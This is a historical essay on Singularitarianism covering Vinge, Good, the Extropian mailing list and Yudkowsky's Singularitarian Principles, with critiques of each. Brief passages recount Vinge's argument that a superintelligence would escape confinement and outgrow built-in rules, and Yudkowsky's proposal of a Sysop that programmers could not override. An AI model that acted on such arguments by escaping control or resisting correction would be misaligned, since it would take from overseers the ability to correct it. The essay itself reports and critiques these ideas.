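# Singularitarianism as the Founding Creed of the Singularity Institute

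## The Extropians, the Singularity and Yudkowsky before 1999

Singularitarianism was an activist doctrine that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, set out between 1999 and 2001. It held that people should work to create a greater-than-human intelligence soon, because it could end death and suffering. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky and two others founded in July 2000, grew out of the doctrine. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long ago turned from hastening superintelligence to preventing the catastrophe it might cause.

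Much of the thinking behind Singularitarianism already existed by 1999. Yudkowsky took its central idea, the Singularity, from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He found his first audience among the Extropians, a libertarian movement of technological optimists who argued on an internet mailing list.

### Vinge, Good and the intelligence explosion

For Yudkowsky, the Singularity is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows. Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *Technological Singularity*, first presented as a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center. He described several ways it could happen. Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds, or large networks might do so along with their users. The link between a person and a machine might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman.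 Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, and Vinge used the steady growth of hardware to estimate a date. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used an analogy from evolution to explain why greater-than-human intelligence would differ from any other big invention. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. A mind that ran such experiments far faster still would leave us behind much as we left the animals behind. It could also make an even more intelligent mind, in less time than the last one took. Vinge thought our existing models of the future would be useless beyond that point.

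Vinge credited the idea of a runaway in machine intelligence to the British statistician I. J. Good, who had described it in the 1960s. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than we could, that machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

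Good defines his machine as better than humans at everything, so it is also better at designing machines. For an explosion to follow, each new machine must be enough better at design to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. Good's argument leaves open whether this would happen, and the Extropians later returned to the question.

Vinge had a different complaint about Good, who he said had caught the essence of the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine would not be our tool, Vinge wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not believe that anyone could stop it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Nor did he think that anyone could keep such a mind locked up. He argued that a person shut in a house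 by jailers who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. He expected rules built into the machine's mind to fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people would buy the rivals.

Vinge thought the Singularity could turn out "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. He also described a good outcome, in which people become their own successors and live as long as the universe does. He held that human beings, as the initiators, still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, but admitted that he did not know which way to push. He also accepted that the Singularity might never happen. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities for the Extropians in a post that appears among those of Finney, Hanson and colleagues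 (1998). He put "no Singularity" second, because programmers might never learn to manage software of that complexity.

In the same post, Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly result from a few more years or decades of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will take forms we understand less well than past advances. A person can accept both claims without wanting the Singularity to happen, and Vinge, despite his technological optimism, said he would be more comfortable regarding it from a thousand years away. Yudkowsky's creed would add the belief that the Singularity was desirable.

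### The Extropian mailing list

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Their leading figure was Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California and ran the Extropy Institute. The Observer (1995) described programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians packed into an apartment in Culver City, keen on boundless growth and contemptuous of pessimism about finite resources. Their mailing list, the movement's main meeting place, began in August 1991, according to More's *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996). Its topics included cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), space colonies, smart drugs and artificial intelligence.

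More set down the Extropians' shared beliefs in a manifesto that he kept revising. The version current when Yudkowsky arrived was *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), which More posted to the list that July. It has five headings: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. More rejected "natural" limits on the human lifespan, backed research into aging and into "uploading" (moving a personality out of its biological body), and looked forward to people remaking themselves as posthumans. He saw optimism as a discipline distinct from faith, because it meant working to bring about the future rather than waiting for God, the State or extraterrestrials to deliver it.

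Extropian politics were thoroughly individualist. More considered coercion unacceptable even for the good of the person coerced, and he promised resistance to anyone who used the State to impose a judgment about which self-experiments were safe. He favored "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies but opposed putting a regulator in charge of it. In his view, no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to steer it, whereas market prices combine what everyone knows. He extended this reliance on markets even to pollution, which he proposed to remedy by privatizing the air, according to the Ottawa Citizen (1995).

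Ben Goertzel, a subscriber to the list and an AI researcher who would later direct research at the Singularity Institute, liked most of the Extropian philosophy, but he wrote in Goertzel and Rongey, *Re: The Extropian Principles*, that he did not get the conceptual connection between libertarianism and futuristic technology. His objection was fair, since believing that machines will transform human life does not settle who should own or inspect them. But the two convictions were presented together on the list, so a young man who learned his futurism there would also have met the suspicion of regulators.

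The Singularity had a modest place in More's philosophy. He mentioned it once, as something that accelerating progress was leading to "in the eyes of some of us". It also fits the philosophy rather badly. Extropian progress consists of many people improving themselves in many ways, coordinated by markets, while a Singularity that begins with one superhuman machine could decide everyone's future at once, however they had been improving themselves.

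The list was at its best as a place to pick arguments apart, and it did this to one of Yudkowsky's in September 1998, in the middle of a long debate on Vinge. Robin Hanson, an economist, had picked out a passage from Yudkowsky's first essay on the Singularity as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. It goes like this. Computers double in speed about every two years while human engineers do the work. Suppose that machines as capable as humans take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, the next three, and so on. Add up the intervals:

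2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and on paper computing power goes to infinity. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense.

Hanson objected that history does not look like this. If the pace of hardware progress depends on the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have quickened as the human population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time. If it depends only on the thinking that goes into hardware research, then doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and nobody expects that. Damien Sullivan, another member, made the related point that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that loop gave exponential growth, but not why it should ever give an explosion.

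The sum comes out very differently if each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before. The machines are twice as fast but have twice as much work to do, so every doubling takes two years, forever, and progress follows the ordinary curve that the computer industry was already on. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder, a question Good had left open.

Yudkowsky, who had turned nineteen the week before, replied the same day and gave up the model. He wrote that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, as opposed to its speed, all of which he expected to make things go faster. His general claim was that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already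 gone, and that this sort of feedback tends to run to extremes. Only some feedback does, and he had no measurement to show that this kind would. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have a machine of transhuman scientific ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed it would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it."

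### Yudkowsky before the creed

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that he never attended college. His boyhood reading is known mainly from his own recollection. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropian list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled growing up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about scientists with outsized ambitions, and wanting to upload himself, build his own planet and explore the galaxy without dying. Regis's book was also among the first ten titles on More's reading list.

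Yudkowsky then borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. The title story, which *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) dates to 1981, is about people who hide behind invented personae in a computer-generated world. Yudkowsky was struck by a largely unrelated remark of Vinge's on page 47, that human history would reach a singularity, a point at which "extrapolation breaks down" and people would need new models. By his own account, he first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

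His essay "Staring into the Singularity" followed within months. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced it to the list on 18 November 1996, at seventeen, as a page "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". In the essay he tried to convey how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human being would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. He also gave what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These ideas are in tension, because if nobody can know anything about life after the Singularity, nobody can know that it is worth hurrying towards. Yudkowsky needed a moral argument to connect them, which the essay also supplied.

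Along with it he published "Algernon's Law", a guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. The law is that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage (otherwise, evolution would probably have found it already). So at this stage he was still thinking about enhancing human intelligence as well as building smarter machines.

By 1998 Yudkowsky had come to favor AI as the route to the Singularity. That year he wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design document that Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called a "200K-tome", which is roughly thirty thousand words if the K stands for kilobytes. Its subject was the kind of program he came to call a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy paper of January 2000, refers readers to the document and describes an AI that starts out dumber than a human but able to redesign itself, then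 uses the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again, until it surpasses us. This is Good's intelligence explosion with a lower starting point. Good's machine already surpasses every human when the process begins, whereas a seed AI only has to be good enough at programming to make a first improvement to itself, which seems to bring the project within reach of a small team.

His attitude was hardening too. In the "Breaker of Dreams" post he admitted that he had got large parts of the 1996 essay wrong. He had been sure that superintelligences would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. He still believed they would be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms". This change made almost no difference to his plans. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would die out sooner or later, and that some generation had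 to choose between Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to put it off. He wrote that his dedication hardly changed for probabilities from 0% to 90%. He presented this as a strength because it let him look at the dark possibilities calmly, but it also meant that very little anyone could discover about the danger would have changed his course.

### The word "Singularitarian", and a list of dates

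Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The older definition survives because Yudkowsky (2000) quoted it in *The Singularitarian Principles* in order to replace it. It described a Singularitarian as one who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". That definition required no action, and even someone who dreaded the Singularity could meet it. According to a recollection reproduced on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky asked Plus for "ownership of the word" when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky then made activism part of the meaning.

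Most of the dates below come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two do not. Yudkowsky printed the date of the 2001 revision at the head of the Principles, and Timelines puts the opening of the Singularitarian mailing list in March 1999, a month too early. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced it on 5 April and asked people not to post until the 11th. (His announcement also contains the phrase "Sunday, March 11th", presumably the origin of the mix-up, but 11 March was a Thursday that year and 11 April was a Sunday.)

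- 18 November 1996: Yudkowsky publishes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- 1998: He publishes the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI".
- 11 April 1999: The Singularitarian mailing list opens.
- 1 January 2000: Yudkowsky publishes version 1.0 of "The Singularitarian Principles" and of "The Plan to Singularity".
- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
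- 19 April 2001: Yudkowsky revises the extended edition of the Principles, the text that survives.
- 15 June 2001: Version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI" appears, on how to design an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay that way.
- 13 May 2006: The first Singularity Summit, the institute's public conference, takes place at Stanford University.
- 6 December 2012: Singularity University, a separate organization, announces that it has acquired the Summit.
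- 30 January 2013: The institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

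## What the Singularitarian Principles say

Yudkowsky wrote "The Singularitarian Principles" to settle who counted as a Singularitarian before the question became urgent. In the preface, he imagined the planet a few years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to set off a runaway. He thought it would be "a madhouse" because everyone who took the Singularity seriously would be trying to influence it. Belief alone would no longer distinguish anyone, so he wanted to narrow the word to mean a person who works to bring the Singularity about.

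*The Singularitarian Principles* lists nine principles. Four are "definitional" (Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism) and define the word "Singularitarian". The other five (Apotheosis, Solidarity, Intelligence, Independence and Nonsuppression) are "descriptive", meaning that most Singularitarians agree with them, but someone can reject any of them and still be a Singularitarian.

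### Drafts and revisions

Yudkowsky divided the principles after a first attempt failed. In draft 0.1, he tried to make every principle an absolute test, strict enough to apply even to an AI that was itself a Singularitarian, but he had to add so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. Four survived, but he felt that they did not convey the spirit of Singularitarianism, so he added the others as description. The descriptive principles rest on opinions about the world that could prove false while a Singularity remained possible and desirable. For instance, someone who decides that endless life is physically impossible has to drop Apotheosis but can still work toward greater-than-human intelligence.

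Version 1.0 of the Singularitarian Principles is dated 1 January 2000. The Principles have a compact edition and an extended one, which Yudkowsky meant as a commentary on the compact one. On 11 October 2000, while recommending the Principles to another Extropian, he looked through them again and remarked that they needed revision. He revised the extended edition, by then numbered 1.0.2, on 19 April 2001, a day after a draft of "Creating Friendly AI" appeared.

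No earlier capture of the page is known, so only the wording hints at what Yudkowsky changed. The three passages that mention Friendly AI are probably additions. Two of them end a paragraph and could be deleted without leaving a gap. The third presents "the invention of Friendly AI" as a new development that has complicated his earlier views. In March 2000, ten weeks after version 1.0, he argued at length about an AI that would protect humanity, but he called it a "Sysop Mind" (a sysop runs a computer system) and never described it as friendly. The principle of Independence, however, is older than the revision, because he was already citing it in September 2000.

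### From believer to activist

Yudkowsky took the word "Singularitarian" from Mark Plus and redefined both halves. He used "Singularity" to mean the event itself instead of the idea of it, and "-arian" to mean an active advocate. A Singularitarian was now "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky had used the word this way since at least April 1999, when he opened the Singularitarian mailing list to pool its members' "time, brains, influence, and money".

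Under Activism, he gave rough percentages for degrees of commitment. Someone who helps when a chance comes along scores 25%, someone who looks for chances scores 50%, and someone who makes plans and creates opportunities scores 80%. He did not fault people for inactivity if they had the will but lacked the time or talent for planning. He admitted that for many Singularitarians, activism might so far consist of waiting for something to do.

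The definition is broad in other ways too. A Singularitarian may want only one kind of Singularity, see it as a means to some greater end, think it merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. Yudkowsky even included people who understood the Singularity as a drastic change caused by accelerating technology. But in a letter published in March 2000 in Dr. Dobb's Journal, a programmers' magazine, he objected that this was not the historical meaning of the word.

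The principle called Singularity is an odd fit among the four definitional principles because it excludes nobody. It concerns how the prospect of a superhuman mind affects people who think about it. Yudkowsky held that the details of what they expect should make little difference to what they do. Someone who expects an economic boom that ends hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become a computer. In practice, he thought, people begin to model themselves on the most intelligent being they can imagine, and become somewhat more rational as a result. A person could doubt this psychological claim and still meet every other condition.

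### Ultratechnology

Under this principle, the Singularity is a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". Yudkowsky distinguished technology from magic by how a person gets the result. Pressing a button is technology, chanting a spell is magic, and doing something "really cool" by pressing a button is ultratechnology. Building an AI, altering neurons and connecting brains to computers all qualify, but a brilliant new philosophy of life does not, however much it sharpens someone's thinking, because greater-than-human intelligence requires better hardware.

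"Natural" also meant that people would make the Singularity happen through their own actions. In Yudkowsky's terms, an event that is bound to occur whatever anyone does is destiny, which has little place in an activist doctrine. When a subscriber to the Extropian list asked him in April 1999 whether the Singularity was inevitable, he replied that it was "Absolutely contingent", because grey goo (self-copying nanomachines that consume everything) might eat the planet first. But he added that if anyone survived, the Singularity would eventually occur. Gordon Worley went further in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, telling newcomers that Singularitarians viewed the Singularity as inevitable and therefore emphasized making it safe.

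Yudkowsky allowed religious belief. Someone who expected the Singularity to trigger the Christian Armageddon could still be a Singularitarian, but had to keep the belief out of the engineering and ideally would mention it once at most. Someone who was working for Armageddon itself should use the name "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky had no objection in principle to magic either. He wrote that he would perform a ritual for creating an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced he had found one, but judging from history, he thought it would not work.

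So the principle governs people's vocabulary and methods but not their hopes. It was partly defensive, because Yudkowsky expected that going public would attract a lot of "loonies" and wanted grounds for treating them as posers.

### Globalism

Yudkowsky reserved the word "Singularitarian" for people who want a Singularity that happens to the human race. In some accounts of the Singularity, the first group to develop the key technology takes control of the universe, and everyone else is left behind or killed. A person who hopes to belong to that group wants something that would count as a Singularity, but Yudkowsky suggested calling such a person a "posthumanist" instead. He compared "Singularitarian" with "libertarian". A libertarian has to want liberty for the whole society, whatever his reasons, because someone who wants it only for himself could just as easily support a dictatorship.

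Globalism requires a willingness to share the fate of humanity, whatever that turns out to be, but it does not require altruism. A Singularitarian can be "in it for the godhood", as long as he believes godhood will be available to everyone else. He can expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as he expects it to exterminate him too. He can even believe that whoever builds the first AI will control everything, if he is willing to let another Singularitarian build it. Yudkowsky himself thought a private Singularity impossible, because the forces involved would pass over the differences between people "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". He kept that opinion out of the definition of Globalism, but he insisted on the definition because he feared that others would hijack the idea and that people would then correctly call Singularitarians Nazis.

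Yudkowsky had a real opponent in mind, or soon had one. A subscriber to the Extropian list who posted as D. den Otter wanted to upload himself and become a superintelligence before anyone else could build one. By March 2000 the two had been debating AI and uploading on and off for some time. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) places an earlier round "a few months back", which would be around the time he published the Principles. Both thought that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to obey, and that an AI's motivations were therefore what Yudkowsky called "a coinflip". Den Otter concluded that the safest course was to become the superintelligence oneself.

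Yudkowsky tried to talk him out of it on purely selfish grounds. Suppose that a thousand people upload themselves and that attack turns out to be easier than defense. They will fight until one of them is left with the whole solar system. If they are evenly matched, each has one chance in a thousand of winning. The alternative is to build a Sysop, an AI that stops them from harming each other and gives each an equal share. Write u(x) for the enjoyment that someone gets from a share x of the solar system:

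Fighting: (1/1000) × u(1)

Sharing: u(1/1000)

Fighting is worthwhile only if having the whole solar system is more than a thousand times as enjoyable as having a thousandth of it, and Yudkowsky was sure that it was not. The thousand uploaders would therefore end up building a Sysop, which was already his own plan. He added in a later message that he was not asking den Otter to give up his selfishness, and maintained that the correct action was the same for an egoist as for an altruist.

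The argument is a good one for a peace treaty between people who can destroy each other. It is much weaker as a case for including the rest of humanity, because a thousand uploaders don't need a treaty with billions of people who pose no threat to them. Den Otter objected on other grounds: only a superintelligence could know how its enjoyment would grow with its resources, mutual deterrence might replace a treaty, and nobody should trust a mind that was rapidly changing itself, whatever instructions it had started with. He also asked where Yudkowsky had got his odds of something like 30% for the AI route against 0.1% for uploading. He accepted a Sysop only "for the time being".

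Under the principle of Globalism, den Otter does not count as a Singularitarian, but the principle gives him no reason to change his plans. It also does not mention consent. A small team could risk the lives of everyone on Earth without asking anyone and still fully satisfy the principle, as long as the team's members risked their own lives too.

### Independence and the other descriptive principles

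Four of the descriptive principles carry Yudkowsky's moral and strategic arguments, and in outline they are short:

- Apotheosis: the Singularity may bring endless life and growth to every human being. He hoped for this outcome without promising it.
- Solidarity: humanity's best chance of survival lies in creating the Singularity as fast as possible, and the Singularity belongs to all of humanity.
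- Intelligence: a greater intelligence would probably find deep arguments that humans have missed. Singularitarians should also value intelligence above every ideology, their own included.
- Nonsuppression: Singularitarians do not try to block the development of other technologies, even those they consider dangerous.

The principle of independence covers how Singularitarians should deal with one another. Each treats the Singularity as a personal goal, so that if all the others died "in a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody, including himself, Vinge and the Singularity Institute, has authority over a Singularitarian unless that Singularitarian grants it. He had inherited a dislike of authority from the Extropians but took it further than they did. He wrote that an organization of a thousand people exists only as a delusion shared by a thousand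 minds, which may be useful but has no moral force. He thought the human habit of sorting people into leaders and followers suited hunter-gatherers, and he did not want Singularitarians to adopt it.

Yudkowsky's example involves three Singularitarians. Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Yudkowsky rejected the common view that Alice is Bob's patron, that Bob owes her gratitude and that Carol works for Bob. In his account, Alice is not helping Bob but using him to pursue her own goal, and Carol is using Bob because his money lets her spend more time writing AIs. The three have "shared ulterior motives" and owe each other no deference.

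This works as long as they agree about the means. Suppose Carol comes to think Bob's design is dangerous, while Alice thinks it is fine. All three still want the same thing and none of them has to obey another, so the principle gives them no way to settle the disagreement, and the decision falls to whoever controls the money or the code. Yudkowsky himself warned that Independence might reflect his personal philosophy more than the other principles did, and that it was "a potential rather than an actuality".

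Yudkowsky nevertheless relied on the Principle of Independence when people teased him. In September 2000 some Singularitarians were discussing whether to call themselves "Singularians", and an Extropian named John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash his mouth out with soap. "This is not a cult," he wrote, adding that he had no authority over any other living thing, and he referred Grigg to the principle. A rule that Yudkowsky wrote himself is not very convincing evidence that he lacked authority. Better evidence comes from Worley, another Singularitarian, who told readers of the FAQ that the Principles were "just his ideas about how Singularitarians should be".

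### Kurzweil's looser definition

The meaning of "Singularity" soon varied, even among Yudkowsky's allies. Worley, like Yudkowsky, defined a Singularitarian as someone who works to produce the Singularity, but he introduced the Singularity as the time when technology progresses infinitely fast. He derived this from the sum of ever-shorter doublings, which Yudkowsky had given up as a realistic scenario in 1998.

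The larger change came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reached far more readers than the Principles had. For Kurzweil, the Singularity was a future period of technological change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly. He defined a "singularitarian" as anyone who understood this and had reflected on what it meant for their own life. This definition required no action, so a person who met it might score zero on Yudkowsky's scale of activism. It also had no equivalent of Globalism. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki article by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, records Yudkowsky's suggestion, possibly a joke, that activists of the original kind should rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

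Usage has since returned almost to Mark Plus's original meaning. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines Singularitarianism simply as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.

### The charge of religion

By the time the Singularity attracted prominent critics, most of them had Kurzweil's version in mind. The best-known attack was *The Consciousness Conundrum*, which the science journalist John Horgan published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. It alludes to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave the sinners behind. Horgan, who was 54 and had a bad knee and a poor memory, said he would love to believe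 in the Singularity. But he thought that a yearning for transcendence was distracting people from poverty, climate change and other serious problems.

He also had a scientific argument, which IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* summarizes. Neuroscientists have not worked out the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes thought, and each person's mind may be too individual for anyone ever to transfer it to another medium. This is a strong objection to uploading but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky's plan, because a seed AI would not have to copy anyone's brain.

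The Principles also contradict the most damaging part of the comparison with the rapture, the idea that belief decides who is saved. Globalism forbids working for a Singularity that saves only believers, and Yudkowsky did not think one was possible anyway. Wiki editors on the Alignment Forum answered the charge of religion in much the same way, arguing that nonbelievers suffer no penalty and believers gain no lasting advantage. They also pointed out that Singularitarians need not hold mystical beliefs. The rules under Ultratechnology confirm this, but it does not answer Horgan. He complained that people believed in the Singularity because they wanted to live forever and that the science did not support them, and people can make that mistake without any mystical beliefs.

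The religious comparison had come up inside the movement years earlier. When Yudkowsky explained in March 2000 that he would probably not give programmers a way to override the Sysop, den Otter answered, "So the Sysop is God." The remark is apt because Yudkowsky was proposing an all-powerful protector that humans could neither correct nor dismiss, and he expected it to be incorruptible. The protector would run on computers, which satisfies Ultratechnology, but the people living under it would depend on its goodness as completely as they would on a god's.

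Yudkowsky worried more about fanaticism than about religion. Under the heading of Intelligence, he conceded that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humor, never excuse muddled thinking because it served the cause, and put the judgment "That's stupid" ahead of any ideology. He showed that humor the day after he published the Principles, when *Memetics* (Yudkowsky, 2000) offered the Extropians ten "suggestions" for spreading transhumanist ideas, all in mock-biblical English. The second was "Thou shalt not lose thy sense of humor." These are good habits, but they rely on the fanatic to notice his own stupidity, and Yudkowsky did not say who else should check.

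Yudkowsky said that the Principles "surely are not articles of faith", and that people could challenge or renounce most of them without losing their standing. He was following Extropian custom. Max More had numbered the successive versions of his own principles like software releases, and he introduced the 1996 text as a set of attitudes that Extropians held in common "to various degrees". People still used religious language. Ben Goertzel called his essay on the Extropian movement *The Extropian Creed* and called the movement's website the "online Bible". In October 2000, Yudkowsky recommended the Principles to Elaine Walker, an Extropian who had just praised an older version of More's text for being easy to remember "and to chant". Yudkowsky, who had distinguished Singularitarians from people "sitting in a circle chanting over a computer", told her that she seemed to care about the same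 qualities as he did.

His stated aims for the Principles sound very much like those of a creed. He wanted to make the community more cohesive, give outsiders a simple summary, make it possible to say "Singularitarians believe", and strengthen people's commitments. He was also less permissive than his disclaimer suggests, since he wanted Ultratechnology and Globalism treated as necessary conditions. So "creed" fits if it means a short public statement of what a group stands for, without implying anything supernatural.

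Horgan's criticism still applies in part to the central belief. Yudkowsky accepted that new facts could disprove individual descriptive principles without weakening the case for a Singularity, but he named no fact that would weaken that case. Under the principle of Solidarity, he wrote that a superintelligence might be a goal worth sharing even if it were certain to exterminate humanity.

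## The moral case for ending death and suffering

Yudkowsky's moral argument for the Singularity starts from the number of people who die. Under the principle of Apotheosis, he wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors "live lives of quiet desperation". He hoped to help by "solving, quite literally, all the problems of the world", and said this was how he got into the subject.

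### The argument in steps

He never set the argument out formally. Put together from the Apotheosis passage and the essay "Staring into the Singularity", it goes roughly like this:

1. About 150,000 people die every day, and most of the living suffer in some way.
2. People have not ended death and suffering because they lack the knowledge and the power to do it.
3. A greater-than-human intelligence could acquire both and end these evils permanently.
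4. People can create such an intelligence, and they can start working on it now.
5. No other work that a person could take up would remove as much evil.
6. So working toward a greater-than-human intelligence is the most effective way to do good.

Yudkowsky says something close to each of the first four steps. He leaves the fifth unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The arithmetic behind the first step is simple:

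150,000 × 365 = 54,750,000

That is about 55 million deaths a year, or just over a hundred a minute. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so roughly one in 110 died each year. The total covers every cause of death, so a woman who dies in her sleep at ninety-five counts the same as a child who dies of malaria. Yudkowsky made no distinction between the two, though many people would call only the child's death an evil that somebody ought to prevent. His list of things he was working to stop includes both "death" and "old age".

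His support for step 2 comes partly from another early text, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999). There he argued that everything separating an internet executive from a hunter-gatherer is knowledge and culture, which he compared to software. He held that the "hardware", the brain itself, had not changed in fifty thousand years, and that technology would soon let people improve it. But this comparison also counts against him, because if people got from the Stone Age to vaccines without better brains, they might get rid of many of the remaining evils in the same way.

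For step 3, Yudkowsky claimed in "Staring into the Singularity" that there are "no hard problems", because a problem is only ever hard for minds that are not smart enough to solve it. On this view, a slightly smarter mind would find some "impossible" problems obvious, and a much smarter one would find all of them obvious. This wording may not date from 1996, because Yudkowsky kept revising the essay. A reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than one updated in 2000. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when computer-based AIs do the research?

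He certainly held the belief by December 1996, when he answered some Extropians, including More, who had criticized his enthusiasm for the Singularity. He told them it was futile to discuss the problems of a world with transhumans in it, because "They'll solve it in seconds." As evidence, he described a program he had written to simulate Life, a mathematical game in which simple rules make patterns grow. He wrote it while a medication was dulling his creativity. The work took days, and the program kept crashing. Later, with a clearer head, he fixed the bugs and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked his readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

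The story shows that a clearer mind can program much faster. But programming is an unusually favorable case, because a programmer can find out almost at once whether a correction works. A treatment for aging has to work in living bodies, which age at their own pace. A superintelligence might predict much of the result, but it would still need measurements of real people to do so.

Computational complexity theory also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that every problem becomes obvious to a smart enough mind. As Pebblebed, an investment firm, points out, the theory calls a problem "hard" when researchers have very strong grounds to think no computing system could solve it efficiently, however intelligent the system. Cryptographers build secure codes from such problems. The essay's claim is therefore probably false as it stands, but step 3 could still be true, since ending disease and old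 age may not involve any problem of this kind.

The larger gap in step 3 is that a superintelligence might be able to help but not want to, so the argument needs the further premise that it would want to. In 1998 Yudkowsky listed several ways in which superintelligences might leave human life alone. In one, to which he gave a "moderate probability", they find our universe inhospitable and easy to escape, so they leave at once, perhaps abandoning a few artifacts. Humanity would then have survived the Singularity, but another 150,000 people would still die the next day.

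In the 1996 exchange, Yudkowsky hardly thought this premise needed discussion. He separated problems that people had to solve before the Singularity, such as how to enhance intelligence, from those that could wait until afterwards. The second group included whether the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical and whether the Singularity was a good thing. For the time being, he wrote, the only answers anyone needed were "of course" and "Almost certainly". But anyone who argues that working toward the Singularity does good cannot postpone the question of whether the Singularity is good.

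### What Apotheosis promises beyond survival

Apotheosis offers much more than an end to death. In 1998, Yudkowsky recalled boyhood dreams that included a faster mind, free from pain, and the Principles extend a version of those dreams to every human being. He described people growing forever in intelligence and strength of personality, "becoming everything we've ever dreamed of being", and allowed that there might be something even better that humans can't imagine. He thought neither freedom from pain nor "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures" would be enough.

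In his first weeks on the Extropian list, Yudkowsky argued that people could redesign their own minds. In a Fortune interview, a nanotechnology enthusiast had said there was no reason that death should happen. The interviewer replied that there was then no reason to be unhappy either, and the enthusiast had no good answer. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to the enthusiast with an answer. People could redesign their minds as well as their bodies, he argued, so anyone who wanted to feel happy could, and there was no reason why people should feel pain or why short-term memory should hold only seven items.

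One worry is that endless life would become boring. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* collects several versions of this worry, including whether an immortal would have to alter his own mind to avoid boredom, like the character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who makes himself enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. An eternity that is bearable only after such changes doesn't sound like growth. Yudkowsky thought he could describe at least one activity that would stay fun without them, but he admitted that the theory was at an early stage.

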